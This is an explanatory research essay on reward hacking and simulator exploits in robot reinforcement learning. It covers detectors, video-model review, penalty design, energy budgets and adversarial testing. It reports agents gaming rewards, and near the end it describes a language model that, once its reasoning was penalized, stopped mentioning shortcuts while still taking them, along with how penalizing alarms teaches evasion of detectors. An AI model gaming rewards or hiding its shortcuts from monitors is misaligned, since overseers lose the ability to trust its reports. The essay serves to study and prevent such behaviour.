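Even an expert watching video will miss an energy leak of a few joules per second or friction that is 20 per cent too high. Physically valid motions can also look absurd, like the swing of the robot arm with the disabled motor. A strange clip is therefore a reason to run the energy checks or the second simulator, but it doesn't prove there is an exploit.

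### Automatic triage

Software can scan every rollout and pick out the few that people should watch. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested this on 15,247 training rollouts from 15 environments, including Atari games and MuJoCo robots. They combined six detectors for different kinds of reward hacking, a term that covers both simulator exploits and faulty rewards. They report that 78.4 per cent of the flagged rollouts were real cases (precision) and that the detectors flagged 81.7 per cent of all real cases (recall).

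These figures come only from the 2,156 rollouts that experts labelled. The other 13,091 took their labels from agreement among the detectors, a method that Shihab and colleagues acknowledge is circular. The experts found reward hacking in 21.3 per cent of their sample, or about 460 rollouts. The reported rates imply that the detectors caught about 375 of these and wrongly flagged about 100 others, or 6 per cent of the rollouts without hacking.

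The precision would be much lower if exploits were rare. Among 10,000 rollouts with 100 exploits, the same detectors would catch 82 and raise about 600 false alarms, so only about one flag in eight would be a real exploit. The flags would still help someone choose what to watch, since they could see most of the exploits in fewer than 700 rollouts instead of watching all 10,000.

Some details of the study are hard to reconcile. Fifteen environments, five algorithms and ten random seeds make 750 training runs, which works out to about 20 rollouts per run. Yet the study reports that hacking typically emerges between rollouts 200 and 800. Both can be true only if the data contain a small sample of each run. The area under the combined detector's ROC curve, a standard measure of accuracy, is also inconsistent: 0.808 in the tables but 0.863 in a figure. The headline numbers therefore need confirmation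 from another group.

The detector meant for bugs in the environment flags any return more than three interquartile ranges above the upper quartile or below the lower one. Its precision is 75.1 per cent and its recall is 79.8 per cent. If the middle half of the returns lies between 900 and 1,100, the rule flags returns above 1,700 or below 300, so it misses an exploit that raises the return from 1,000 to 1,400. The rule also fails once an exploit is common. If 30 per cent of recent rollouts earn 2,000 points from an exploit, the upper quartile is 2,000 and none of them is an outlier. The quartiles should therefore be calculated from rollouts known to be sound.

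Another detector compares the reward with a separate measure of the true goal. For the MuJoCo robots, this measure was energy efficiency, which is a poor choice for finding simulator exploits. A robot that gains energy by exploiting the simulator needs less work from its motors, so it would look unusually efficient.

### Video models as reviewers

Vision-language models can answer questions about images and video, so in principle they could watch every rollout. In *GlitchBench* (2023), an early test using still images from video games, OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 45.9 per cent on glitches involving physics, collisions and misplaced objects.

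*RefGlitch-Bench* (Yu, Wiens and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a shooting game with five kinds of added glitch. Two of these, bodies passing through surfaces and objects floating in the air, resemble simulator faults. Half of the 1,000 test frames contained a glitch. When shown each frame alone, GPT-5 found only 34 per cent of the glitches, though 88 per cent of the frames it flagged did contain one. When also shown a clean frame of a similar scene from the same video, it found 64 per cent with almost the same precision. Adding the clean frame raised the share of glitches Gemini 3 Flash found from 61 to 98 per cent, but the model flagged so many clean frames that its overall accuracy fell from 67 to 63 per cent.

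The results were worse on 1,000 frames from real games, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was 54 per cent without a reference frame and 60 per cent with one that the system chose automatically. With the reference frame, the system flagged 91 per cent of the frames with glitches but also 71 per cent of the clean ones, so using it to select frames for human review would save little time. One cause of the poor accuracy was that a third of the reference frames contained glitches themselves.

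Robot developers have an advantage here because they can record a trusted controller in the same scene from the same camera, which gives them a clean reference. Low frame rates are still a problem. Yu and colleagues sampled their game videos at five frames per second. At that rate, a simulator with 4 ms physics steps runs 50 steps between frames, so a model can see a foot sunk into the floor but will usually miss a contact that lasts one step.

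Models that watch whole videos have to find faults nobody has described to them and identify when they occur. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (2026) notes that earlier methods, which match clips to prepared descriptions or choose from a short list of answers, are not enough for this. *PhysVista* (2026) tested models on real and AI-generated videos and found that they recognize the content of a scene well but are less reliable at reasoning about its physics. New models appear every few months, so a developer should test the current ones instead of relying on these results.

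*Principia* (2026) suggests a way to do this. It shows models some videos that obey a physical relation and others made to break it, then checks their pass-or-fail answers against the correct ones. A developer can do the same by switching on a known fault in the simulator, such as a false contact or missing friction, and mixing the resulting clips with sound ones. The test also works for human reviewers, and the share of faults they notice helps determine how many clips they need to watch. A reviewer who notices 15 of 20 planted faults needs about 400 clips for a 95 per cent chance of catching an exploit that occurs in 1 per cent of rollouts, compared with 300 for a reviewer who notices every fault.

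## Do penalties on implausible motion stop exploits?

Penalties on implausible motion act earlier than video review, which catches an exploit only after training has reinforced it. They subtract reward for motions that no real robot should make, such as shaking a joint at high speed, so training is less likely to reinforce those motions. These penalties are standard in work on walking robots and suppress many crude exploits, but an exploit can still persist if it earns more reward than they subtract.

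### The common costs

At each step, the policy usually receives

r = r_task − (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …).

Here r_task is the reward for the task itself, such as walking at the commanded speed. Each c is a penalty calculated from the motion, and its weight w sets how much it lowers the total reward.

| Cost | Formula | Exploit it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Squared torque | Σ τ² | Pressing limbs hard against each other or the floor to provoke the contact solver |
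| Mechanical power | Σ max(0, τω) | Flailing limbs |
| Change of action | Σ (a − a_previous)² | Vibration that gains energy from the integrator |
| Joint acceleration | Σ α² | Rapid twitching, as in Sims's swimmers |
| Foot slip | Horizontal speed of a foot on the ground | Skating on faulty friction |
| Collision force | Force on parts that should not touch anything | Launches from false contacts |

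In these formulas, τ is the torque at a joint, ω is the joint's angular velocity, α is its angular acceleration, and a is the command the policy sends to the joint.

*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses penalty weights of 0.1 for change of action and foot slip but only 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for joint acceleration. The small acceleration weight still matters because the squared accelerations of a vibrating joint are very large. If a robot with 12 joints walks by swinging each joint 0.3 radians to either side twice a second, its acceleration penalty averages about 0.003 points per step. If it shakes each joint by 0.1 radians ten times a second, the penalty is about 0.23 points, or 70 times as much. For a swing of a given size, the penalty grows with the fourth power of the frequency, so it falls mainly on the fast shaking that earns reward through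 integration errors.

A penalty on motor power can create an exploit if its formula rewards braking. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) subtracts the sum of τω, motor torque times joint velocity, from the reward. When a motor brakes a moving limb, τω is negative, so subtracting it adds reward. A policy could let a false contact throw a leg, then brake the leg with the motor and earn reward for absorbing energy that the simulator had created. Counting only positive power removes this bonus but leaves braking unpenalized. Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, penalize braking power above 150 watts to keep policies from exploiting the way the simulator clips motor torques. Their humanoid succeeded in 91 per cent of 360 trials in real homes, but that result reflects the whole system and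 is weak evidence about this one penalty.

Contact penalties differ in a similar way. The *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026) penalizes the number of body parts that touch something with more than 1 newton of force, excluding certain ankle and wrist parts. It uses the largest force in the recent sensor history, so a brief contact still counts, but a 2,000-newton contact gets the same penalty as a 2-newton one. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) squares the part of the landing force above 1,100 newtons, so exceeding that limit by 200 newtons gets four times the penalty of exceeding it by 100.

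### Which weights work

Suppose an honest gait earns 1 point per step at a cost of 4, and a vibrating exploit earns 3 points at a cost of 20. Standing still earns nothing and costs nothing. With a weight w, the three options are worth

1 − 4w, 3 − 20w and 0.

The intended gait scores higher than the exploit if w is above 0.125, and higher than standing still if w is below 0.25. At w = 0.2, for example, the gait scores 0.2 points and the exploit scores −1.

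Now suppose the exploit earns 6 points. The honest gait beats the exploit only if w is above 0.3125, and it beats standing still only if w is below 0.25, so no weight makes the honest gait the best option. The exploit is the best option until w reaches 0.3, and above that the robot does best by standing still.

A suitable weight exists only if the exploit earns less reward per unit of cost than the honest gait. The gait earns 0.25 points per unit, while the exploit earns 0.15 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, so the second case has no suitable weight. Exploits that get their energy from the simulator are a serious problem because they may need very little torque. An exploit that earns 3 points at a cost of 2 beats the honest gait at every weight.

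One option is to penalize implausible motion only above a threshold. With a threshold of 10, the intended gait gets no penalty and the exploit is penalized for the 10 units above it, so any weight above 0.5 makes even the 6-point exploit score lower than walking. The drawback is that an exploit with 9.9 units of implausible motion gets no penalty either.

Another option is to cap the task reward. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, trained a four-legged robot to follow speed commands with a reward that shrinks exponentially with the speed error. This reward peaks at the commanded speed, so going faster earns less. If the example had a cap of 1 point, the exploit would earn 1 point and incur a penalty of 20, and any positive weight below 0.25 would work. Half-Cheetah rewards speed without a cap, so its cartwheeling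 agents could have earned enough to outweigh almost any penalty. A cap doesn't help against an exploit that follows the commands accurately.

Developers don't know in advance how large a penalty the exploit will incur, so they find the weights by trial and error. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that testing a single weight can take hours or days of training. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) proposes adapting the weights during learning instead.

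### Standing still and stopping early

Robots can learn to stand still to avoid falls or penalties. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that policies trained from scratch often stop before the hardest obstacles, such as balance beams, because trying to cross could lead to a fall. Singh saw the same behavior when penalizing policies for entering states where a learned simulator is uncertain. One of these policies never fell, but only because it stood still instead of following its speed commands.

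Raising the penalties gradually can help, because the robot then learns to walk while mistakes are penalized lightly. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025), which includes two penalties specifically to discourage exploiting the simulator's physics, raises the weight of its penalty on changes in action from 0.2 to 8 during training. However, the robot may also learn an exploit while the penalties are low. *Light-Loco-Parkour* relaxes the task reward instead, so the robot can slow down to climb or vault without losing reward, as long as it keeps advancing at roughly the commanded pace.

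Penalties can also teach a robot to end the rollout early. In the example above, a gait that uses no exploit loses 0.2 points per step at w = 0.3, or 200 points over 1,000 steps. A robot that loses points at the same rate but falls after ten steps loses only 2. Unless the policy has already learned to stand still, training will favour falling early. This may have happened to another of Singh's policies trained with the uncertainty penalty. It fell in every rollout, and the learned simulator predicted those falls by about step 17, so the policy was not exploiting a failure to predict falls.

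The penalty for falling has to exceed what the robot gains by falling, which here is about 198 points. The humanoid project uses a penalty of 500. The developer can also give a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, but the robot then earns the bonus for standing still too. A third option is to replace any negative total reward with zero. This removes the reason to fall, but once the total has reached zero, more violent motion adds no further penalty.

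### The Humanoid penalty that was always zero

A penalty also has to be charged. Humanoid, a standard task in the Gymnasium library, rewards a simulated two-legged robot for walking forwards. According to the manual page, the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, the reward per step is

5 + 1.25v − 0.1 Σ a² − contact cost,

where v is the forward speed in metres per second and a the torque command at each joint. The 5 points are a bonus for being healthy, which means that the torso is between 1 and 2 metres above the ground. The contact cost is 5 × 10⁻⁷ times the sum of the squared contact forces, up to a limit of 10 points.

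In version 4 of the Humanoid task, the contact cost was always zero. Earlier versions had the same bug when run with newer releases of MuJoCo. The GitHub bug report *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* describes it for Ant, a similar task with a four-legged robot. All 84 contact values among the robot's 111 observations were zero even while it stood on the ground. In Humanoid, the bug meant that the robot could slam its feet into the floor without penalty. A contact force of 1,000 newtons should have reduced its reward by half a point per step, as much as it gains by walking 0.4 m/s faster.

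The health bonus also had a fault. Until version 5, the robot received it at every step, even when unhealthy. A fall ends the rollout by default, so the robot gained at most one extra bonus, but the step in which it fell earned the same bonus as any other. The Farama Foundation, which corrected both faults in version 5, says that robots learn faster with the corrected bonus.

Training runs normally when a penalty is zero, so the fault is easy to miss. Meanwhile, researchers had used these tasks in hundreds of papers. One participant in the GitHub discussion argued that comparisons between methods were valid within one MuJoCo version but not across versions. Dropping the robot from a height and checking that the contact cost rises would have caught the fault. Reading the logs is less reliable because, before version 5, the field for the torque penalty sometimes contained the contact cost instead.

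Humanoid's torque penalty is weak even when it works. Running all 17 motors at full torque subtracts 0.27 points per step, so an exploit that adds 0.22 m/s to the robot's speed offsets the whole penalty.

### A learned score for natural motion

Instead of listing everything a robot should not do, a developer can reward it for resembling recorded motion. *PALo* (2025), a project on four-legged robots, adopts this approach because agents may exploit loopholes in complicated reward functions. The best-known version, adversarial motion priors, comes from computer animation. Escontrela and colleagues applied it to a real robot, the four-legged A1, using 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German shepherd. The method works as follows:

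1. Software converts the dog's recorded movements into positions and velocities of the robot's body and joints.
2. A second neural network, the discriminator D, looks at pairs of successive states. It learns to output 1 for pairs from the recording and −1 for pairs from the policy's rollouts.
3. Each step of the policy earns a style reward,

   r_style = max(0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²),

   which is 1 if the discriminator takes the motion for the dog's, 0.75 if D is 0, and 0 if D is −1.
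4. The policy trains on 0.35 r_task + 0.65 r_style, while the discriminator keeps learning from the policy's latest motions.

The researchers compared this with a reward with 13 hand-written style terms, mostly penalties, and with the task reward alone. They measured the cost of transport, which is the motors' positive power divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed.

| Commanded speed | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
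|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of transport, task reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Cost of transport, hand-written terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport, motion prior | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Actual speed, task reward only | 0.42 m/s | 0.82 m/s | 1.22 m/s | 1.61 m/s |
| Actual speed, motion prior | 0.36 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 1.11 m/s | 1.52 m/s |

With the task reward alone, the robot moved by violently vibrating its feet on the ground. Escontrela and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate simulator dynamics. The robot followed the speed commands more closely than the one trained with the motion prior, so its task reward did not reveal the problem. The motion was too violent to try on the real A1 robot. Both the penalties and the motion prior removed the vibration.

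The low cost of transport doesn't by itself prove that the remaining gaits are sound, since free energy from the simulator would lower it too. The tests on the real A1 are better evidence, because the policy trained with the motion prior also followed speed commands on that robot.

A motion prior has the same basic weakness as a penalty. The style reward can't exceed 1, so a policy can lose at most 0.65 points per step by moving unnaturally. If the task reward were 1 point for each metre per second, an exploit would only need to add 1.9 m/s to make up for this loss. Escontrela and colleagues avoided the problem by capping the task reward.

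The discriminator's input also excludes forces, so a policy could receive the full style reward for trotting exactly like the dog on a floor with far too much grip, or with motors stronger than any real ones. And the method needs recordings that suit the task. *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that for very dynamic movements it is hard to find a task reward that doesn't conflict with the style reward. When several recordings fit the same task, the policy may learn the easiest style or a blend of styles.

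### Hard limits instead of prices

A developer may know how much energy a robot should use without knowing what price would make it use that much. Constrained reinforcement learning starts from the limit and adjusts the price automatically. The aim is to maximize the average return J while keeping the average cost C at or below a limit b. A common method uses the expression

L = J − λ(C − b),

where λ plays the role of the weight. The policy is trained to increase L for a while. If its cost then exceeds b, the algorithm raises λ, and if the cost is below b, it lowers λ, though never below zero. The two adjustments alternate until the cost settles near the limit.

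Huang and colleagues used this method to train BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid, with limits on energy use and on asymmetry between its legs. They chose the energy limit by lowering it in steps. This limit is easier to interpret than a penalty weight because it is a physical quantity. The robot used about 2.3 times less energy than with ordinary reinforcement learning and penalties, and about 6 times less than with a conventional controller that plans from a model. It also took lighter steps and shook less. The researchers measured efficiency but did not test for simulator exploits.

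A limit on average cost does not prevent the 6-point exploit. Suppose the limit is 4, which is what the honest gait needs. A policy can use the exploit a fifth of the time and stand still otherwise. Its average cost is then exactly 4, but it earns 1.2 points per step, compared with 1 for the honest gait, because the exploit earns more reward per unit of cost.

A limit on every step rules out any exploit that breaks it, however much reward the exploit would earn. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) comes close to this with Bolt, a two-legged robot with point feet. It requires the probability of violating each limit to stay below a small value ε, and enforces this by treating violations as termination conditions during training, so that the robot loses the reward it could have earned afterwards. If ε is 1 per cent, however, a rollout of 1,000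 steps can still contain ten violations on average, and a robot needs only one to launch itself from a false contact.

### Energy budgets

Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, gave the robot a fixed amount of energy per rollout. The software keeps a running balance e, which starts at e₀ and changes at each step by

eₖ₊₁ = eₖ − max(0, τₖ · Δqₖ),

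where τₖ · Δqₖ is the sum over all joints of torque times the angle turned during the step. If a motor applies 2 newton metres while its joint turns 0.05 radians, the balance falls by 0.1 J, so a budget of 10 J lasts for 100 such steps. Braking earns no refund. When the balance reaches zero, the rollout ends.

This calculation is exact for any step length, as long as the torque stays constant during the step. To choose the budget, Zanella and colleagues first trained an agent without one, ran it 100 times and took the largest amount of energy it used. They then trained new agents with that budget to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. These agents reached the same return as agents without a budget, which at times spent almost 50 times as much energy during training. The agents with a budget learned more slowly, because running out of energy cut many early attempts short. Zanella and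 colleagues also warn that rewards must not be negative, since an agent that loses points at every step might learn to empty the tank to end the attempt.

Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, added a limit on how fast the energy may flow. They trained a robot arm in MuJoCo to find its way through a maze by touch, using different limits, then tested three policies per setting on 100 rollouts each.

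| Limits in training and testing | Average successes per 100 rollouts |
|---|---|
| No energy limit | 100 |
| Budget of 8 J | 99.3 |
| Budget of 4 J | 91.3 |
| Budget of 8 J and a flow limit of 0.7 watts | 62 |

The last figure has a standard deviation of 40, so the result depended heavily on the training run. Limits that are too tight can prevent learning. But the unlimited policy's perfect score is also misleading, because the policy consistently broke a flow limit of 0.5 watts when Zhang and colleagues tested it with one.

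The researchers also tested a filter that reduces the arm's stiffness and torques whenever a command would exceed the limits. With the filter, no policy broke an energy limit. They recommend adding it only after training, because during training it would correct bad commands before they had any effect, and the policy would never learn to avoid them. On the real arm, the policies trained with energy limits succeeded in all nine trials, and the policy trained without them succeeded in two of three. These are too few trials to show a difference in reliability.

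An energy budget limits the work done by the agent's motors, so it misses energy added by simulator errors. When a false contact threw the can out of its basket, the can gained 2.4 J while the robot's motors did no work on it, so the budget would not have counted this gain. A budget can even increase the incentive to use such exploits. If a jump without exploits takes 60 J and the budget is 50 J, the agent can jump that high only by getting the missing 10 J from the simulator.

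One remedy would be to count the energy residual against the same budget, so that energy gained from simulator errors uses it up like any other energy. The reward would then depend on the output of an exploit detector.

### Penalizing the alarm

Subtracting points whenever a detector raises an alarm can train a policy to exploit a fault without triggering the alarm. Suppose a simulator fault can give a robot up to 1 J per step, each joule adds 10 points, and taking more than 0.1 J raises an alarm that subtracts 20 points. Taking the full joule then scores −10 points, taking nothing scores 0, and taking exactly 0.1 J scores 1. Training will favour a policy that takes 0.1 J at every step.

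Penalizing the quantity itself works better. With a penalty of 15 points per joule, the policy loses reward for any free energy, however small. The penalty should apply to the accumulated residual, so that a sound integrator's harmless errors cancel out. Some useful signals have no natural quantity to penalize. Zhou and colleagues' contact detector, for example, combines several thresholds, and penalizing its false alarms would push the robot towards standing still.

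Penalizing a detector's alarms also makes them a poor measure of how many exploits remain. Suppose a detector catches 80 of the 100 exploits in a batch of rollouts, and after training with a penalty on alarms, it catches 8. There may be only 10 exploits left, or the policy may have moved to kinds the detector misses, and there are still 100. The developer can't tell which from the number of alarms, so they need a separate check that never affects the reward, such as a second physics engine. A motion prior is somewhat better protected because its discriminator keeps learning from the policy's new motions, but the discriminator can learn only from the data it receives.

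Google found a similar effect in a language model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Talk of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. In a comparable run without this penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

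The comparison with robots is limited because a language model can stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it, whereas a robot can't reduce its squared torque without using less torque. A cost on the physical state changes the motion itself, which is why the penalties on the A1 removed the vibration. A detector's alarm is an intermediate case because it depends on the physical state, but a policy can often avoid triggering it by changing the size or timing of an exploit.

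Even a penalty on a physical quantity depends on the simulator reporting that quantity correctly. In Gymnasium's Humanoid, the reported contact force was zero while the robot stood on the floor. If a contact error produces a large push but a small reported force, a penalty on contact force will miss it, and training will tend to favor that error over errors that are penalized.

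## Can testers find exploits before the learner does?

Most penalties and video reviews deal with a fault after a policy has begun to use it. A developer can also look for faults before training starts with an adversarial tester, a program or agent whose task is to find exploits. The learner, however, will try far more states than the tester. If a contact error occurs in one state out of a million, a test of 10,000 random states has a 1 per cent chance of hitting it, while a training run that visited 200 million random states would hit it about 200 times. But the tester can recognize any broken law of physics the first time it happens, while the learner responds only to errors that raise its return.

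### Random states and physical laws

Property-based testing checks a stated property on many random inputs, according to *RoboDx* (2026), a paper on faults in robot software. For a physics engine, the tester puts bodies in random states, runs the simulation and checks that colliding balls keep their total momentum, that no energy appears from nowhere and that nothing ends up inside or behind a wall. The inputs should include extreme values, because an overflow like the one in Feldt's aircraft brake simulation occurs only under an enormous force.

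A related method uses metamorphic relations, which state how the output must change when the input changes in a known way. *RoboDx* shifts and rotates a robot's whole mission and checks that the path shifts and rotates with it. A tester can check friction the same way by turning a sliding box and its starting velocity by 30 degrees on a flat floor. The box's path should also turn by 30 degrees. An engine can fail this test if its simplified friction law makes friction point in the wrong direction, even when its energy balance looks normal.

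Random states have to be physically possible, or the tester will report errors caused by bad inputs as engine bugs. Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023) report in *PHYFU* that when they set the joints of a robot arm at random, over 70 per cent of the poses were invalid, for example with the palm inside a hard surface. They solved this by starting from one valid state, applying random forces and collecting the states the simulation passed through.

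One program for finding simulator errors is a fuzzer, which feeds a system large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. It uses the rule that, without friction, two different starting states under the same forces can't lead to the same final state. The fuzzer shifts a starting state slightly, then uses the simulator's gradients (its calculation of how the final state depends on the starting state) to adjust the shift until the two final states match. The simulation is wrong if they match while the starting states still differ, and the gradients are wrong if the adjustment never makes them match.

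Xiao and colleagues ran 80,000 tests in 192 hours on the engines Brax, Warp, Taichi and Nimble. They found 5,932 inputs that triggered errors, though 341 of these showed no obviously wrong pattern and may be false alarms. Many of the errors were in the gradients. In Brax's bouncing-ball test, 669 inputs gave a gradient in the wrong direction, but only 145 gave wrong positions. Wrong gradients can mislead training methods that use them, but a policy can't earn reward from them as it can from false motion. The number of inputs also overstates the number of bugs. By publication, the researchers had traced seven bugs with the developers' help, and the developers had fixed two.

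One bug in Nimble could easily have become an exploit. When several objects collided at the same moment, the engine applied each impulse twice, which doubled the total momentum. Another bug made Brax check for contacts only at the end of each time step, although bodies can touch at any moment during the step. A user had independently found the Brax bug after agents trained in Brax performed poorly.

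Choosing inputs carefully helps testers find faults that occur only when several conditions coincide. The fuzzer prioritized starting states far from those that had already passed, which typically raised the number of errors found by 30 to 40 per cent, and by as much as 195 per cent. The gains were largest in the ball tests on Brax and Nimble, where some errors appeared only when several objects collided at once. Selecting these states took less than three of the 192 hours.

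The fuzzer's rule fails when there is friction, because two boxes that slide to a stop can end in the same place from different starts, so it can't be used for walking robots. Checks on energy, momentum and overlap still work with friction, but placing objects at random may not be enough to trigger a fault. In the hide-and-seek experiments that Dharna and colleagues recount, agents got rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall. A useful test of that wall would push objects into its corners from many directions, as hard as the agents can.

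Testing the engine alone also misses faults in how an application uses it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 500 clips of physics failures in games for *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*. Forty per cent showed violations of gravity, such as a police car hovering above a street, and 13 per cent showed faulty collision detection. Most clips came from YouTube, so these shares reflect what players notice and post, which would rarely include a fault as small as an energy leak of a few joules.

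### Agents that explore

An agent pressing random inputs rarely reaches a distant roof or the far side of a level, but it can learn to get there if it is rewarded for visiting new places. In a simple version, the developer divides the map into cells and gives a reward of 1/√n for the nth visit to a cell, so the first visit earns 1 point and the hundredth earns 0.1. An agent that ends up below the floor or outside the map has found a hole in the level's geometry.

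Game studios have tried this on large maps. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) at the game company Electronic Arts trained agents to seek novelty in a complex 3D level. The agents learned the movements needed to reach different parts of the map. *CCPT* (2022) combines novelty with imitation, so that agents explore around routes a person has demonstrated. It also uses the novelty reward to pick out the runs that contain bugs, such as objects without collision boxes. In *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) used a team of cooperating agents. By three measures of coverage, the team explored more of a 3D game than a single agent did, and in less time.

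Novelty rewards can also be exploited. Whidden, whose account Dharna and colleagues reproduce, trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. The agent stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new images. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem. A robot tester rewarded for new joint positions could similarly spend its time waving an arm.

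Testers also cannot check every state of most robots. If a robot has 12 joints and the developer divides each joint's range into 10 parts, there are 10¹² poses, before counting velocities and contacts. A run of 200 million steps can visit at most 0.02 per cent of them, so the tester has to concentrate on the states that a learner is likely to seek out.

*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) takes this approach with the ice-hockey game NHL26. Its agents look for many different ways to score goals with a high success rate, because the developers care about exploits that win games. This resembles training the learner several times and forcing it to find a new solution each time. The method should find the exploits that earn the most reward first, but it can miss a fault that becomes rewarding only after the developer changes the reward.

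Exploring agents also need a way to recognize a fault when they reach one. In a game with no energy balance to check, this may have to be a video model. The best method Li and colleagues tested judged 69 per cent of clips correctly. Half of the clips showed a failure, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Comparing the agent's position with the map is a more reliable way to detect a hole in a wall.

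### Rewarding the violation itself

In a physics simulator, the developer can reward the tester directly for breaking the laws of physics. The energy residual seems a natural reward, but rewarding every positive residual would also reward harmless errors. For example, the semi-implicit spring is sound, but its energy swings by 0.4 J about six times a second. A tester rewarded for each rise would collect about 2.5 J per second, or 50 J in 20 seconds, far more than the 2.4 J from the can's false contact.

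A better reward uses the accumulated residual Sₖ, the running sum behind the second energy alarm, and pays only when it reaches a new high:

Mₖ = max(Mₖ₋₁, Sₖ),

qₖ = Mₖ − Mₖ₋₁.

Here M is the highest sum so far, starting at zero, and q is the tester's reward. The rewards in a rollout add up to the largest unexplained energy gain. The tester now earns at most 0.4 J from the spring, however long it swings.

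A tester trained this way would probably rediscover the rapid twitching of Sims's swimmers and the shaking that moved soft robots across the floor, because more shaking gives more energy and so provides a steady signal to learn from. It would have more trouble finding a collision that launches the robot only at one exact angle, because nearly every attempt would earn no reward and so give the tester little to learn from. A small extra reward for overlap depth could lead the tester towards such collisions.

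The tester would also find errors in the energy check. The false gain from miscalculated damping grows with the square of the speed, so 0.047 J per step at 1 m/s becomes 1.2 J at 5 m/s, and the tester would learn to swing damped joints fast. Bouncing on soft contacts could also produce false gains. The developer will probably have to repair the check several times before the tester reports real faults.

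This reward misses the same exploits as the energy check, so the tester needs separate rewards for crossing walls and for friction beyond the specified limit. The tester may also find leaks that no useful task would involve. Adding the task reward to q focuses the tester on leaks that also increase the learner's reward.

### Walking on elbows and sliding on hips

Some testers look for varied behaviours and keep the best example of each kind. In 2015, Cully and colleagues used one such method, MAP-Elites, to prepare a six-legged robot for damage such as a broken leg. They described each gait by the share of time that each foot touched the ground, and searched in simulation for the fastest gait for every combination of these shares. The search even found a gait for the combination they had assumed was impossible, with all six feet at zero. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.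 The measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the flip did not count.

Batra and colleagues had a similar surprise with a simulated humanoid. They were looking for varied gaits and removed the condition that ends a rollout when the torso drops too low. They told Dharna and colleagues that the robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, torso and hands in the air, as if gliding. Each foot was almost never on the ground.

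Dharna and colleagues call the hip sliding an exploit and group it with bugs in hand-written physics engines, but they don't identify a bug. Hip sliding and elbow walking are both possible under correct physics. Neither is a simulator exploit unless the speed depends on an error, such as hips that slide more easily in the simulation than a real robot's would. Running the policy with measured friction would settle that. The searches did expose an assumption, never written into the task, that moving forward requires feet.

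The hip sliding also shows why a tester should sometimes run without termination conditions, which can hide behaviour that returns as soon as someone relaxes them for a new task.

A developer can use the same kind of search to look for false physics by including some categories that are physically impossible. For example, they could sort jumps by height and by the work the motors do. Raising a 12 kg robot by half a metre takes about 59 J. If the robot starts at rest with no energy stored in springs, no valid jump can reach that height on 40 J of motor work, so any policy that fills that category is getting extra energy from a simulator error.

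### Comparing the agent with a planner

A failed test can mean that the agent is bad or that the task is impossible. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that tries to tell which. It generates 10,000 combinations of environment and task, spreading the values evenly over the range of each setting. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that solves each task, testing candidates in the simulator without using the agent's policy. AIProbe attributes a failure to the agent if the planner solves the task, and to the environment if the planner finds no solution.

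The researchers tested the original agents and versions with deliberate defects, such as missing information about the surroundings. The average results over ten runs were:

| Task | Solvable | No solution found | Original agent's failures on solvable tasks | Failures with missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid with lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 |
| Three agents sharing a space | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 |
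| Avoiding another aircraft | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 |

In the lava task, the original agent failed only when the task had no solution, so more training would not have helped. The aircraft results are harder to trust because the agent that couldn't perceive its distance from the other aircraft failed less often than the original, and another table in the same paper lists only about 54 failures in total for the original.

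AIProbe uses "environment error" to mean an impossible task, and it does not look for incorrect physics. Its planner acts through the same simulator as the agent, so it would treat a wall that wrongly lets the agent through as a legitimate route. A developer could use this to look for exploits by setting tasks that correct physics makes impossible, such as leaving a sealed room. Any solution the planner finds is then evidence of a fault. If it finds none, there may still be a way out, because the search stops at a limited depth or when time runs out.

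### Attackers, auditors and simulators

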